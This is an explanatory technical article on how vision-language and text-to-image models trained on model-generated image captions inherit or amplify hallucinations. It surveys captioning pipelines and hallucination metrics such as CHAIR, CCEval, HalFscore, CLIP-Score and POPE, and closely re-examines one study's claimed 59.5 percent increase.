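# Hallucination in models trained on generated image captions

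## What are generated captions, and why are models trained on them?

Generated captions are image descriptions written wholly or partly by a model. Developers use them to train vision-language models, which take an image, usually with some text, and produce text, and text-to-image models, which produce images from text. Developers once trained both kinds mainly on text that people had attached to images on the web. They now often replace or supplement that text with generated captions, a practice they call recaptioning. Generated captions are cheaper than human-written ones and more detailed than web text, but they also contain hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support. A model trained on these captions may learn to make such statements itself.

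### How a vision-language model learns from captions

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A connector, usually a small neural network, converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted patches and any instruction, and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer connector that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one "visual token". The language model therefore works from a compressed version of the picture and cannot recover details that the encoder or connector has lost.

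Training on image-caption pairs works by next-word prediction. Given an image and the first words of its caption, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | image, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the caption's token at position t. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the words that the caption in fact contains. Note that the formula compares the prediction with the caption and at no point compares the caption with the image. If the caption mentions a fork and there is no fork, the update raises the probability of "fork" just as it would for a correct word.

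Developers apply this procedure at different points in training. The Qwen team first trains only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens that include image-caption pairs, and then trains all three parts together on about a trillion tokens of mixed data. Microsoft's Mage team relies more on captions in *Mage-VL* (2026), where about 350 million dense captions, which are long descriptions covering many objects, attributes and relations, make up most of the first training stage. Fine-tuning applies the same loss to a model that can already describe images. It usually uses far fewer examples, but even a small number can change how long the model's descriptions are and what they tend to mention. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues at Tencent began training their specialised captioner by fine-tuning on 43,408 examples (*Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*,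 2025).

### Three texts for one picture

*From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph from COCO, a widely used collection of images with short human captions. The human caption is "A girl is sitting at a table set with sandwiches and milk." The generated caption, from the dataset ShareGPT4V, is well over a hundred words long. It places the girl in a cozy kitchen, gives her a green shirt and a fork, and mentions a sandwich, a bowl of fruit and a plate of vegetables, but not the milk. It also describes a striped tablecloth and a man on a couch in the background, and includes guesses that the girl is savouring her food and that the scene is a family meal. Hirota and colleagues mark parts of this text as hallucinated and object that it describes a gender not present in the image. The man on the couch is the only male figure the caption mentions.

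On a web page, the same photograph would more likely carry alt-text, which is text attached to an image in the page's code. The alt-text might read "Sunday lunch at Grandma's", for example, which may be true but is of little use to a model learning what a sandwich looks like. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, describes raw web captions as short, noisy and more about context than visual content.

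Hirota and colleagues found that, for the same images, COCO's human-written captions averaged 11.3 tokens and ShareGPT4V's generated captions averaged 166.1. Coverage, the share of the objects they counted in an image that the caption mentions, was 42.6 percent for the human captions and 61.7 percent for the generated ones, so even the longer captions left out more than a third of those objects.

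### How developers generate captions

The most direct way to generate a caption is to show the image to a strong model and ask for a description. ShareGPT4V was made this way with GPT-4V. The result depends heavily on the instruction. *Lens* (2026), a paper on an image generator, asks for a caption accurate enough to reconstruct the image, with counts where possible and the names of landmarks and celebrities, which gives the captioner many occasions to guess. *Pristine Models* (2026) uses a more cautious instruction, asking Gemini 3.1 Pro for about forty words on what is clearly visible, and also supplies each image's existing category label. The label should prevent mistakes about the main subject, although a wrong label can be copied into the caption.

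In another method, a language model merges the outputs of specialised detectors with an existing caption. For the dataset FuseCap, object detectors and other vision models extracted information from each image, and ChatGPT combined it with the original caption. Because the language model receives only text, it cannot check the detections against the image, and it can attach a correctly detected colour to the wrong object. In more recent pipelines, the model that writes the caption also receives the image. In *JoyAI-Image* (2026), a text-reading model first extracts the visible words, and a captioner then describes the image using those words. In *VIVECaption* (2026), one model identifies which known characters appear and another writes the caption, so a mistaken identification puts a wrong name in the caption.

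A language model can also rewrite existing text. CapsFusion, again using ChatGPT, combines a short generated caption with the original web text. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found repetition in about 3 percent of its generated video captions and used a small Llama model to rewrite them "vividly" in under thirty words. This removed the repetition, but a rewriter without access to the image cannot correct errors, and the instruction to be vivid may encourage it to embellish.

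Web text also often contains true facts that nobody could learn from the image alone. Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the useful ones by prompting GPT-4o to describe the image, then consult its title and add names of people and places only where they could be inferred from the image. The output still contained many hallucinations, and the team reviewed it by hand. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) likewise gives its captioner web text as context and does not treat it as ground truth.

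Finally, a model can caption images for its own further training. Zhang and colleagues had their captioner write eight captions for each image, used a separate critic model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the captioner to prefer the best. They then repeated this with the improved captioner. In a looser version of this loop, the Qwen team used a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to recaption web images for its successor, Qwen3-VL. When models are trained this way, their blind spots also shape the training data, and only an outside check, such as a critic or a human reviewer, can add what the model fails to see.

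### Why recaptioning has become normal

The most obvious reason to train on generated captions is cost. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open dataset of 103.8 million images, calls human captions "prohibitively expensive" at the scale of hundreds of millions. Generating captions still takes compute, and recaptioning used about 79 percent of the roughly 175,000 GPU-hours that the dataset required. But the compute per caption can be very small. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports captioning about 490 million images in some 12,700 GPU-hours, or about a tenth of a second of GPU time per caption. People writing one caption a minute would need about eight million hours for the same job.

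The captioner doesn't have to be large either. *RubiCap* (2026) recaptioned about 3.5 million images with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Vision-language models trained on these captions performed better than an identical model trained on captions from GPT-4V.

The other reason is that generated captions are detailed, and detailed captions tend to produce better students. The student is the model that learns from the captions, and the teacher is the model that wrote them. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on 20 million images with alt-text and another on 20 million images with captions they generated. The average score over 15 tests rose from 53.1 to 59.4. The gain is not guaranteed, since a model trained on an older generated dataset, Recap-DataComp-1B, scored 52.1, slightly below the alt-text model, though on a different sample of images.

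By 2026 the practice was routine. Oh and colleagues call recaptioned data "now standard" for text-to-image training. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to build an open image generator, reports that most text-to-image models have used generated captions since DALL-E 3 popularised them. The table lists some recent examples.

| Source | Purpose | Images captioned | Captioner |
|---|---|---|---|
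| Oh and colleagues | text-to-image training | about 490 million | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| *Mage-VL* | vision-language model | about 350 million | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| Zeng and colleagues | text-to-image model | 168 million | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B |
| Aubin and colleagues | text-to-image training | 103.8 million | Florence-2-Large, InternVL3-8B, ShareGPT4V-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Zhang and colleagues | mainly vision-language training | 100 million | fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B |

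Many developers now store captions of several lengths. In *GPIC* (2026), a corpus of 100 million images, 45 percent of the captions are short, 45 percent are medium, and the rest are long captions or keyword lists. In the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), the short captions average about 21 tokens and the long ones about 235.

Four of the five captioners or sets of captioners in the table come entirely from the Qwen family. Aubin and colleagues chose several unrelated captioners because relying on one skews the distribution of the text and can make the student perform worse on unfamiliar prompts. Relying on one family could also spread its errors across many students. Qwen2.5-VL already wrote captions for Qwen3-VL, which then wrote captions for Mage-VL. The Mage team refined its captioning prompt over ten rounds, using GPT-5 to score the captions for completeness, redundancy, coherence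 and accurate transcription of visible text, but none of these criteria directly penalises an invented object.

### What counts as a hallucination

A caption can misdescribe its image in several ways, which are worth distinguishing because a method that detects one may miss another. Most of the examples below come from *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Rawte, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), in which annotators sorted the errors in 2,000 captions of news photographs.

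- Object: the caption mentions something absent, such as a building behind a person who is standing in front of none.
- Attribute: the thing is there but has a different colour, material or other property. One caption turned a man in red into a woman.
- Count: the caption gives five people where there are more.
- Relation: the objects are right and their arrangement is wrong, as when a fork lying beside a plate ends up in someone's hand.
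- Text: the caption misreads visible writing. One model read "julian" where a sonogram said "GIRL!!".
- Identity: the caption names the wrong person or place. Sam Altman became Sergey Brin, and a coast in Newfoundland became Brittany.

Identity is hard to classify because a name taken from alt-text may be correct even when nothing in the picture supports it. The definition used here still counts such a name as a hallucination. This seems right for training, since the student will later have to produce names without the alt-text.

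Oh and colleagues estimated how often such errors occur in six public training datasets with captions of at least a sentence. They split the first 64 words of each caption into single claims and had a large model check each claim against the image. Depending on the dataset, about 7 to 22 percent of the claims were unsupported.

A caption that leaves out the milk is incomplete, but it contains no false statement about milk. Rawte and colleagues nevertheless count the omission of key details as caption hallucination. *CaptionQA* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether a reader could answer questions about an image from its caption alone, shows why omissions and false statements need separate counts. In one set of results, captions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B led to correct answers for 37.2 percent of the questions, contained no answer for 61.8 percent, and led to wrong answers for only about 1 percent.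 A single accuracy figure would have made the captions look mostly false, although nearly all the failures were omissions.

### Three comparisons

Whether training on generated captions is harmful depends on what they are compared with. Generated captions are usually much longer than human ones, as ShareGPT4V's are than COCO's, so a difference in errors may come from the length of the captions rather than from who or what wrote them. A fair test needs human captions of similar detail, which exist only in small numbers. *VisionPangu* (2026), for example, used DOCCI, a dataset of long descriptions written by people, for its compact captioner.

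A comparison of long and short captions should use the same writer for both, so that it measures the effect of length. A longer caption contains more claims, so it is more likely to include at least one false claim even if each claim is just as reliable. The result can therefore depend on whether errors are counted per caption or per claim.

The remaining comparison is between a student and its own training captions. Hirota and colleagues write that models "inherit" and "amplify" the faults of their data. Here, a student inherits a fault if it repeats the kinds of error found in its training captions, and amplifies the fault if its error rate is higher than theirs on the same measure. Suppose that 10 in 100 training captions mention an object that is not in the image. A student that makes this error in 10 of 100 new captions, with the same sorts of object, has inherited the fault without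 amplifying it. If it does so in 15 of 100, it has amplified the fault. A student can inherit a fault and still make fewer errors than its teacher, so evidence of inheritance alone does not show whether training has made the problem worse.

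## How are invented details and coverage measured?

To compare a student's errors with those in its training captions, researchers need a measure that works on both. The most common is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. Earlier measures scored a caption by its similarity to captions written by people, and could give a higher score to a caption with an invented object. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, for example, the earlier measure CIDEr gave 0.87 to a caption that placed her on a non-existent bench and 0.54 to one that did not mention a bench. CHAIR checks only whether the objects a caption mentions are in the image.

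### Two error rates and coverage

CHAIR has two versions, one per object and one per caption:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

A captioner could score zero on both by writing "a photo" every time, so researchers often report coverage as well:

coverage = true objects mentioned ÷ all true objects in the image

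Take the photograph of the girl at the table again, with its short human caption and its long ShareGPT4V caption. Suppose, for illustration, that it shows six types of object that CHAIR recognises: a person, a dining table, a sandwich, a cup, a bowl and a chair. Counting each type once gives these scores:

| | Short caption | Long caption |
|---|---|---|
| True objects mentioned | person, table, sandwich | person, table, sandwich, bowl |
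| Invented objects mentioned | none | fork, couch |
| Per-object error rate | 0 of 3 (0%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| At least one invented object? | no | yes |
| Coverage | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Across the two captions, the per-caption rate is 1 in 2 and the per-object rate is 2 in 9. The long caption adds one true object and two false ones to those in the short caption. The man on the couch does not count as an error, even if nobody is there, because he is a "person" and that type is already on the list because of the girl. The milk in the short caption does not count either, because milk is not one of CHAIR's types.

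### Why human captions score zero

CHAIR needs a list of the objects actually in each image. Rohrbach and colleagues built these lists for COCO, whose annotators had outlined and labelled objects of 80 types. The lists combine these labels with any objects of the same types mentioned in the image's human-written captions. A list of synonyms matches words to types, so "player" counts as a person.

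Rohrbach and colleagues used both COCO's object labels and people's captions because each source misses some objects. The labels include "dining table" but not the coffee tables and side tables that people also call "table", and people leave many labelled objects out of their captions. Measured error rates were higher with only one source, and the researchers judged the extra errors to be mostly false alarms.

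The method counts every object mentioned in a human reference caption as truly present, so these captions always score zero, even if an annotator mistook a spoon for a fork. Hirota and colleagues report that both CHAIR rates are 0 for COCO's human captions, while 20.7 percent of the ShareGPT4V captions contain an invented object and 5.7 percent of the objects they mention are invented. The ShareGPT4V figures are informative, but the zeros don't show that people describe images without error.

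A fairer baseline would score each human caption against only the labels and the image's other human captions. A human caption could then fail the test, although some correct words would still count as errors, such as "coffee table" when only one annotator mentioned it.

### What CHAIR cannot detect

The limit of 80 object types affects the measurement of coverage as well as errors. Tablecloths aren't among the 80, so a caption gets no credit for correctly describing one and no penalty for inventing one. Wrong colours, materials and positions aren't counted as errors.

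Matching words without their context causes further mistakes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had to drop "orange" from their analysis because CHAIR counted the colour as an invented fruit. They also describe a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as an error, although the caption doesn't say anyone is there. CHAIR also misses some errors, such as when a caption describes two people but the image shows only one.

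Later measures relax some of these limits. *ALOHa* (2024) uses a language model to score objects of any type and does not penalise a caption for objects it mentions as uncertain. OpenCHAIR, which the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes, tests captioners on images that a text-to-image model generated from captions whose objects range beyond the 80 types.

### Why longer captions look worse

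Suppose that each detail in a caption is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A caption with k details is then fully correct with probability (1 − e)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ.

If each detail independently has a 5 percent chance of being invented, the chance that a caption contains at least one invented detail is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, for a caption with 3 details, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, for one with 10. The expected per-object rate is 5 percent for both, but the per-caption rate makes the longer caption look almost three times as bad.

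Hirota and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern. FuseCap's captions average about 40 tokens, roughly a quarter of the length of ShareGPT4V's. From FuseCap to ShareGPT4V, the per-caption rate more than doubles, from 9.2 to 20.7 percent, while the per-object rate rises much less, from 4.0 to 5.7 percent. Besides length, the two datasets also differ in captioning method.

A model can also look accurate because it writes very little. Using CHAIR, *HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found an invented object in only 1.4 percent of the model InstructBLIP's captions on one set of images, where the captions averaged 2.3 words. On another set, where the captions were about 108 words long, 72 percent contained an invented object.

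One remedy is to set the same length limit for every model. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) tests models at limits of 64 and 512 tokens. Zhai and colleagues developed another test, CCEval, which uses detailed captions of 100 images. GPT-4 extracts the objects from each caption and compares them with a list of true objects. CCEval also reports coverage. Zhai and colleagues kept the captions' length and number of objects similar across models.

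### Why real errors cluster

The CCEval results can be used to test the formula. The predictions below apply it to each model's per-object rate and average number of objects.

| Model | Objects per caption | Per-object rate | Predicted per-caption rate | Measured per-caption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 9.2 | 19.7% | 87% | 72% |
| LLaVA-13B | 9.3 | 23.8% | 92% | 79% |
| Shikra-7B | 9.1 | 24.4% | 92% | 83% |
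| InstructBLIP-7B | 8.0 | 22.3% | 87% | 72% |

All four models have fewer faulty captions than the formula predicts. Variation in caption length may explain some of the gap, but errors also tend to occur together. For example, if 100 captions have 10 details each and 50 errors in total, about 40 captions contain at least one error when errors are independent, but at most 25 do when errors always come in pairs.

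Errors cluster partly because some images are dark, crowded or unusual, and a model that misreads one object in them is likely to misread others. An error can also lead to more errors, because the model bases each word on the words before it. Rohrbach and colleagues compared a captioner with a version they had prevented from naming absent objects. After an invented object, the rest of the sentence differed between the two in 47.3 percent of cases, and sometimes a second invention followed the first, such as a chair after a cat. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that removing an early invention reduces later ones. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) found a similar pattern in text-only models, where a false sentence is more likely to precede another false sentence.

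The formula also assumes that the error probability is the same throughout the caption, but errors usually become more likely towards the end. Chen, Yang and colleagues tried to detect invented objects using only their position in the caption. They scored this method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen invented object as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Across six models, position alone averaged 79.7 percent, close to the 81.3 percent of the best method that used the models' internal signals.

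*Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) offers a partial explanation: models tend to mention finer details, which are presumably harder to see, later in the caption. A longer caption has more chances to be wrong, and its later details may also be less reliable, so even the per-object rate does not fully correct for length.

### Checking each claim

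CCEval checks only whether objects exist. A measure that also covers colours, counts and relations has to split the caption into individual claims and check each one.

*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) measures invented details and coverage with Decomposed NLI, which is based on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Gemini splits the generated caption into short claims, compares each claim with a detailed reference description of the image, and labels it as entailed, contradicted or neutral. In the paper's example, "there are ducks swimming in the water" is entailed and "there are at least four ducks" is contradicted. "The atmosphere is tranquil" is neutral because the reference neither supports it nor rules it out.

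The automatic evaluation counts neutral claims as neither supported nor contradicted. This avoids penalizing true details that the reference omits, but it also misses invented details about things the reference doesn't cover.

Decomposed NLI gives four scores. "Descriptiveness precision" is the share of the caption's claims that are entailed. "Descriptiveness recall", which measures coverage, is the number of entailed claims divided by the number of claims in the reference. The other two scores are the matching ratios for contradicted claims, but their printed formulas appear to be swapped. The formula for contradiction precision divides by the number of claims in the reference, and the one for contradiction recall divides by the number in the caption. Yet the paper's text describes contradiction precision as the likelihood that a claim in the caption is false, which requires dividing by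 the number of claims in the caption.

The results support the text over the formulas. In the human ratings, contradiction precision and descriptiveness precision add up to 100 percent in 11 of 12 rows, for example 19 and 81. They would be unlikely to do so this often unless they had the same denominator. The remaining row adds up to 103.6, probably because of a typing error. Contradiction precision is therefore best read as the caption's error rate per claim.

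HalFscore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *PerturboLLaVA*, represents each caption as a graph. GPT-4o extracts triplets such as "clock, on, wall" or "mirror, is, pink", which become objects and links between them. It does the same for a dense human caption of the image, and then matches the two graphs to find which concepts the generated caption invented or left out. The scores are

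precision = 1 − invented concepts ÷ concepts in the generated caption

recall = 1 − omitted concepts ÷ concepts in the human caption

HalFscore = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If a generated caption contains 20 concepts, the human caption contains 30, and 15 match, precision is 75 percent, recall is 50 percent and HalFscore is 60 percent. A caption with 50 percent precision and 75 percent recall would also score 60 percent, despite being much less accurate. HalFscore alone therefore cannot show whether training kept descriptions accurate while making them more complete, so precision and recall also need to be reported separately.

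The definition of an invented concept is also ambiguous. The paper describes it as one that contradicts the human caption, but its formula for precision holds only if every unmatched concept counts as invented. In that case, a generated caption loses precision for mentioning a real lamp that the annotator left out.

### Why CLIP-Score can miss small errors

CLIP-Score compares a caption with the image, so it needs no reference description. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on 400 million image-text pairs moved the embeddings of matching images and texts closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart. CLIP-Score is based on the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which rises as their directions become more similar.

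This works well for finding a caption that belongs to a different picture, but less well for finding a wrong detail in a mostly correct one. During training, the general subject was usually enough to tell the right text from the others, so training did little to teach CLIP the difference between three dogs and four. CLIP also turns the entire caption into a single embedding, and one wrong word among a hundred may barely change it. Fuller descriptions can score higher too, as examples in *AlignGPT* (2024) show, so extra correct details could outweigh an invented fork. The original CLIP also accepts at most 77 tokens, so it would miss more than half of a typical ShareGPT4V caption, including the later part, where inventions are more common.

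One of the scorers in *Symbal* (2026) scores one sentence at a time, which avoids the length limit but not the other problems. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) tested a CLIP variant designed to be sensitive to how words combine. It averaged an AUROC of 52 on single sentences from recent captioners, barely better than guessing. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) used CLIP to locate the wrong words in a text and found about 34 percent of the wrong nouns but only 8 percent of the wrong numbers.

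### Why yes/no questions can give a different answer

Another approach is to ask the model about objects directly. The best-known test of this kind, POPE, asks "Is there a … in the image?" about objects that are present in half the cases. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) explains that POPE's hardest version asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the image, such as a refrigerator in a kitchen scene.

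Zhai and colleagues tested four models on both POPE and CCEval. On POPE's hardest version, Shikra did best, answering 83 percent of questions correctly, and LLaVA-7B did worst, with 57 percent. In detailed captions, however, 24.4 percent of the objects Shikra mentioned were invented, compared with 19.7 percent for LLaVA-7B. *THRONE* (2024) also found that progress on yes/no questions can be unrelated to progress on free captions.

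The two tests measure different behaviour. LLaVA-7B answered "yes" to 87 percent of the questions, and this tendency to answer "yes" explains much of its poor result. The tendency matters less in a caption, where the model chooses what to mention. A model may also correctly answer "no" when asked whether there is a fork, but still write "fork" in a caption after describing a plate, a knife and a meal. Yes/no questions do not include the model's own earlier sentences, so they cannot show how one error leads to another. For a student model trained to write captions, a good POPE score is therefore weak evidence of accurate captions.

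### When the judge is also a model

Decomposed NLI, CCEval and HalFscore use language models to split captions or judge claims, and many newer tests use a vision-language model to check captions against the image. These models can handle any kind of object or attribute, but they introduce their own errors.

Models used as judges tend to overlook their own mistakes. Saito and colleagues had people mark the errors in captions from several models, then tested how well models could find them. On captions written by Llama-4, GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 78.4, but the same version of Llama-4 reached only 59.9. Most other judges also scored below 70 on these captions, so its low score was partly because the errors were hard to find. But GPT-4o also rated its own false sentences as more likely to be correct than Llama-4's false sentences. Judges were also poor at noticing wrong counts and directions,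 and they gave higher scores to sentences from the start of a caption even when they saw each sentence alone.

A text-only judge depends on how accurate and complete its reference is. Another of *Symbal*'s scorers uses a model to caption the image, then asks a language model whether a claim agrees with that caption. The judge will accept an error that the new caption repeats, and it may reject a true claim about an object that the new caption leaves out.

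Even an unbiased judge can distort a comparison. Suppose it catches 70 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones. If 5 percent of the claims in the training captions are false, it flags 8.25 percent of all claims, more than half of them wrongly. If 10 percent of the student's claims are false, it flags 11.5 percent. The student's true error rate is twice that of the captions, but its measured rate is only about 40 percent higher. A judge from the same family as the teacher could distort the result further by missing the teacher's errors, which would make the student look worse by comparison. A judge from the student's family could miss the student's errors and so hide a real increase over the teacher's error rate.

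Checking a sample by hand can reveal such problems. Yanuka and colleagues had three people compare each sampled claim with the image, and their ratings correlated fairly strongly with the automatic labels (0.73 for models trained on human captions and 0.67 for those trained on generated ones). But the overall rates could still differ widely. Among models trained on generated captions, the share of claims labeled as contradicted was 38.9 percent for PaliGemma and 38.1 percent for TinyLLaVA under the automatic judge, but 19 and 52.1 percent under the human raters. The raters saw only 20 images per model, so chance may explain part of the difference, but these figures suggest a large gap between the two models that the automatic labels did not show.

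## Do models invent more than the generated captions they learned from?

Hirota and colleagues compared human and generated captions, and also trained a student model on each set and scored the captions it wrote. They report that training on generated captions can "increase hallucination by 59.5%". All their students had higher error rates than the captions they learned from. But how much of this rise came from the training is much less certain, because the training captions had advantages that the students lacked.

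### How the experiment worked

The researchers took four sets of captions for the images in COCO's training set: the human captions, and captions generated with the ShareGPT4V, FuseCap and CapsFusion methods. They scored each set with CHAIR, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the captioning model BLIP on each set for five epochs (passes through the data). (The paper calls the model BLIP but cites work describing its successor, BLIP-2.) Each of the four fine-tuned models captioned the images in COCO's validation set, which were not used for fine-tuning, and the researchers scored these captions with CHAIR too.

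The three generated sets were written from different information. ShareGPT4V's captions come from the image alone. Hirota and colleagues credit GPT-4V with all 1.2 million, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *ShareGPT4V* that GPT-4V wrote only about 100,000, half of them for COCO images. They used these to train a smaller model, Share-Captioner, which captioned 1.2 million images, including 118,000 from COCO. Share-Captioner therefore wrote many, and perhaps all, of the ShareGPT4V captions in the experiment. When ten volunteers compared the two models' captions for 100 images, they preferred GPT-4V's in 38.2 percent of cases and Share-Captioner's in 35.3 percent, and found the rest comparable. This suggests similar overall quality, but a preference vote can't show whether Share-Captioner invented more than GPT-4V.

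In *FuseCap*, Rotstein, Bensaïd and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to write only 20,000 example captions, then trained a smaller language model on them to write the rest. The language models worked from the human caption and the output of vision models, including a detector trained on 1,600 types of object. Hirota and colleagues show one case in which the human caption describes a woman smiling while she eats dinner, and the FuseCap version adds a smiling man in black glasses who is not in the picture.

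*CapsFusion* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is designed to merge a web image's original text with a short caption from BLIP, but in the experiment the original text was presumably COCO's human caption. For a photograph of a boy by a counter putting food in his mouth, the merged caption also mentions a little girl eating a sandwich. She may be BLIP's description of the same child. CHAIR would count neither the girl nor the man in black glasses as an error, since both pictures already contain a person.

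In each cell of the results table, the first figure is for the training captions and the second is for the student's own captions.

| Training captions | Length in tokens | Coverage | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.3 → 10.9 | 42.6% → 45.7% | 0% → 4.7% | 0% → 3.1% |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 → 15.3 | 44.6% → 48.0% | 3.5% → 7.2% | 2.2% → 4.4% |
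| FuseCap | 39.8 → 42.0 | 59.4% → 56.9% | 9.2% → 13.2% | 4.0% → 6.3% |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 → 153.8 | 61.7% → 56.3% | 20.7% → 21.5% | 5.7% → 6.9% |

The students wrote captions about as long as those they were trained on. The two trained on the shortest captions covered slightly more of the objects in an image than their training captions did, while the two trained on the longest covered slightly less. In every row, both error rates were higher for the student than for its training captions.

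### Where the 59.5 percent comes from

The paper does not give a formula for its headline figure, but the published rates reproduce it. For each generated set, divide the rise in the per-object rate by the rate before training:

- ShareGPT4V: (6.9 − 5.7) ÷ 5.7 = 21 percent
- FuseCap: (6.3 − 4.0) ÷ 4.0 = 58 percent
- CapsFusion: (4.4 − 2.2) ÷ 2.2 = 100 percent

The three average 59.5 percent. The same calculation for the per-caption rate gives 4, 43 and 106 percent, which average about 51 percent. Both averages are reconstructed from the table.

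An average of relative increases gives most weight to the sets that started with the fewest errors. CapsFusion's captions are the most accurate of the three generated sets, so a rise of 2.2 percentage points doubles their error rate. That doubling accounts for more than half of the headline figure, and without CapsFusion the average would be 39 percent. Another reasonable method is to average the three rates first and then compare the averages. The average per-object rate rises from about 4.0 to 5.9 percent, a relative increase of 48 percent, and the average per-caption rate rises from 11.1 to 14.0 percent, an increase of 25 percent. The increase in this one experiment therefore ranges from a quarter to three-fifths, depending on the method.

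The headline also leaves out the students trained on human captions, since no percentage increase can start from zero. In percentage points, the order of the sets is quite different:

| Training captions | Rise in per-object rate | Rise in per-caption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.1 points | 4.7 points |
| FuseCap | 2.3 points | 4.0 points |
| CapsFusion | 2.2 points | 3.7 points |
| ShareGPT4V | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |

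The model fine-tuned only on human captions shows the largest rise on both measures, while the model fine-tuned on ShareGPT4V, the set with the most errors, shows the smallest. If amplification meant only a rise in percentage points, human captions would be the worst training data of the four, but Hirota and colleagues plainly do not conclude that.

### Why the training captions had an advantage

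The rise from zero is largely a product of the scoring, because COCO's human captions cannot fail CHAIR. The student, however, captions a new image without seeing what people wrote about it, and any of its mistakes can count against it. Any captioner can be expected to make some mistakes. Rohrbach and colleagues tested earlier models, all trained on COCO's human captions, and found an invented object in 7.4 to 17.7 percent of captions, depending on the model. The BLIP student's 4.7 percent is low by comparison.

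FuseCap and CapsFusion captions are partly protected in the same way. Both methods build on the human caption, and CHAIR automatically counts any object copied from it as real. FuseCap's caption-writing model also received the detector's output. The models trained on these captions had only the image, which probably explains some of the increase in errors.

ShareGPT4V's captions were generated without human captions to copy from, so comparing them with the output of the model trained on them is more equal. In the second table, the rise is greatest for the human captions, smaller for the two sets that borrow from them, and smallest for ShareGPT4V. This order fits the explanation well, though four sets are too few to prove it. It is not the order one would expect if errors in the training captions were the main cause of the rise.

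Rotstein and colleagues' own results support this too. They trained one BLIP model on FuseCap captions and another on the original captions of the same images. On COCO, the FuseCap captions averaged a CLIP-Score of 80.3, and the model trained on them scored 78.5. The original captions averaged 76.7, and the model trained on those scored 75.3. The gaps were similar, at 1.8 and 1.4 points. CLIP-Score detects invented details poorly, and the scores for captions and models come from different samples of images. Still, the similarity suggests that a captioner usually falls somewhat short of its training captions, whoever wrote them.

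The difference in images also matters in Hirota and colleagues' experiment, which scored the training captions on one set of COCO images and the students' captions on another. The two sets contain the same sorts of photograph and should be about equally hard to describe, but they may not have been equally familiar to the captioners. Share-Captioner had trained on GPT-4V's descriptions of 50,000 COCO images, and it may have described those images better than it would describe new ones. When Rohrbach and colleagues tested one captioner on combinations of objects that were not in its training data, its per-caption error rate rose from 8.4 to 11.3 percent. The effect should be smaller on COCO's validation images, which were not selected to contain new combinations.

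### The ShareGPT4V student

With these advantages set aside, the ShareGPT4V student provides the best evidence for amplification. Of the objects it mentions, 6.9 percent are invented, compared with 5.7 percent in the captions it learned from. Writing more cannot explain the increase, because its captions are 7 percent shorter and their coverage is 5.4 points lower.

The per-caption rate hardly moved, going from 20.7 to 21.5 percent. The two CHAIR rates are linked in a way that helps to explain this:

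objects mentioned per caption = (per-caption rate ÷ per-object rate) × invented objects per faulty caption.

If every faulty caption contained exactly one invented object, the ShareGPT4V training captions would mention about 3.6 objects each (20.7 ÷ 5.7), and the student's captions about 3.1 (21.5 ÷ 6.9). The true numbers will be higher where faulty captions contain several inventions. But if the average number of inventions per faulty caption is similar for the teacher and the student, the student mentions fewer objects and gets a larger share of them wrong, and these two differences nearly cancel out in the per-caption rate.

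The rise of 0.8 points could also be chance. COCO's validation set exists in versions of about 5,000 and 40,000 images, and the paper doesn't specify which was used. With 5,000 images, the standard error of a rate of 21.5 percent is about 0.6 points, so a rise of 0.8 would not be unusual. With 40,000, it would be about 0.2 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The per-object increase is less likely to be chance, because each caption contributes several objects. However, the paper reports only one run for each training set, so the variation between students trained on the same captions is unknown.

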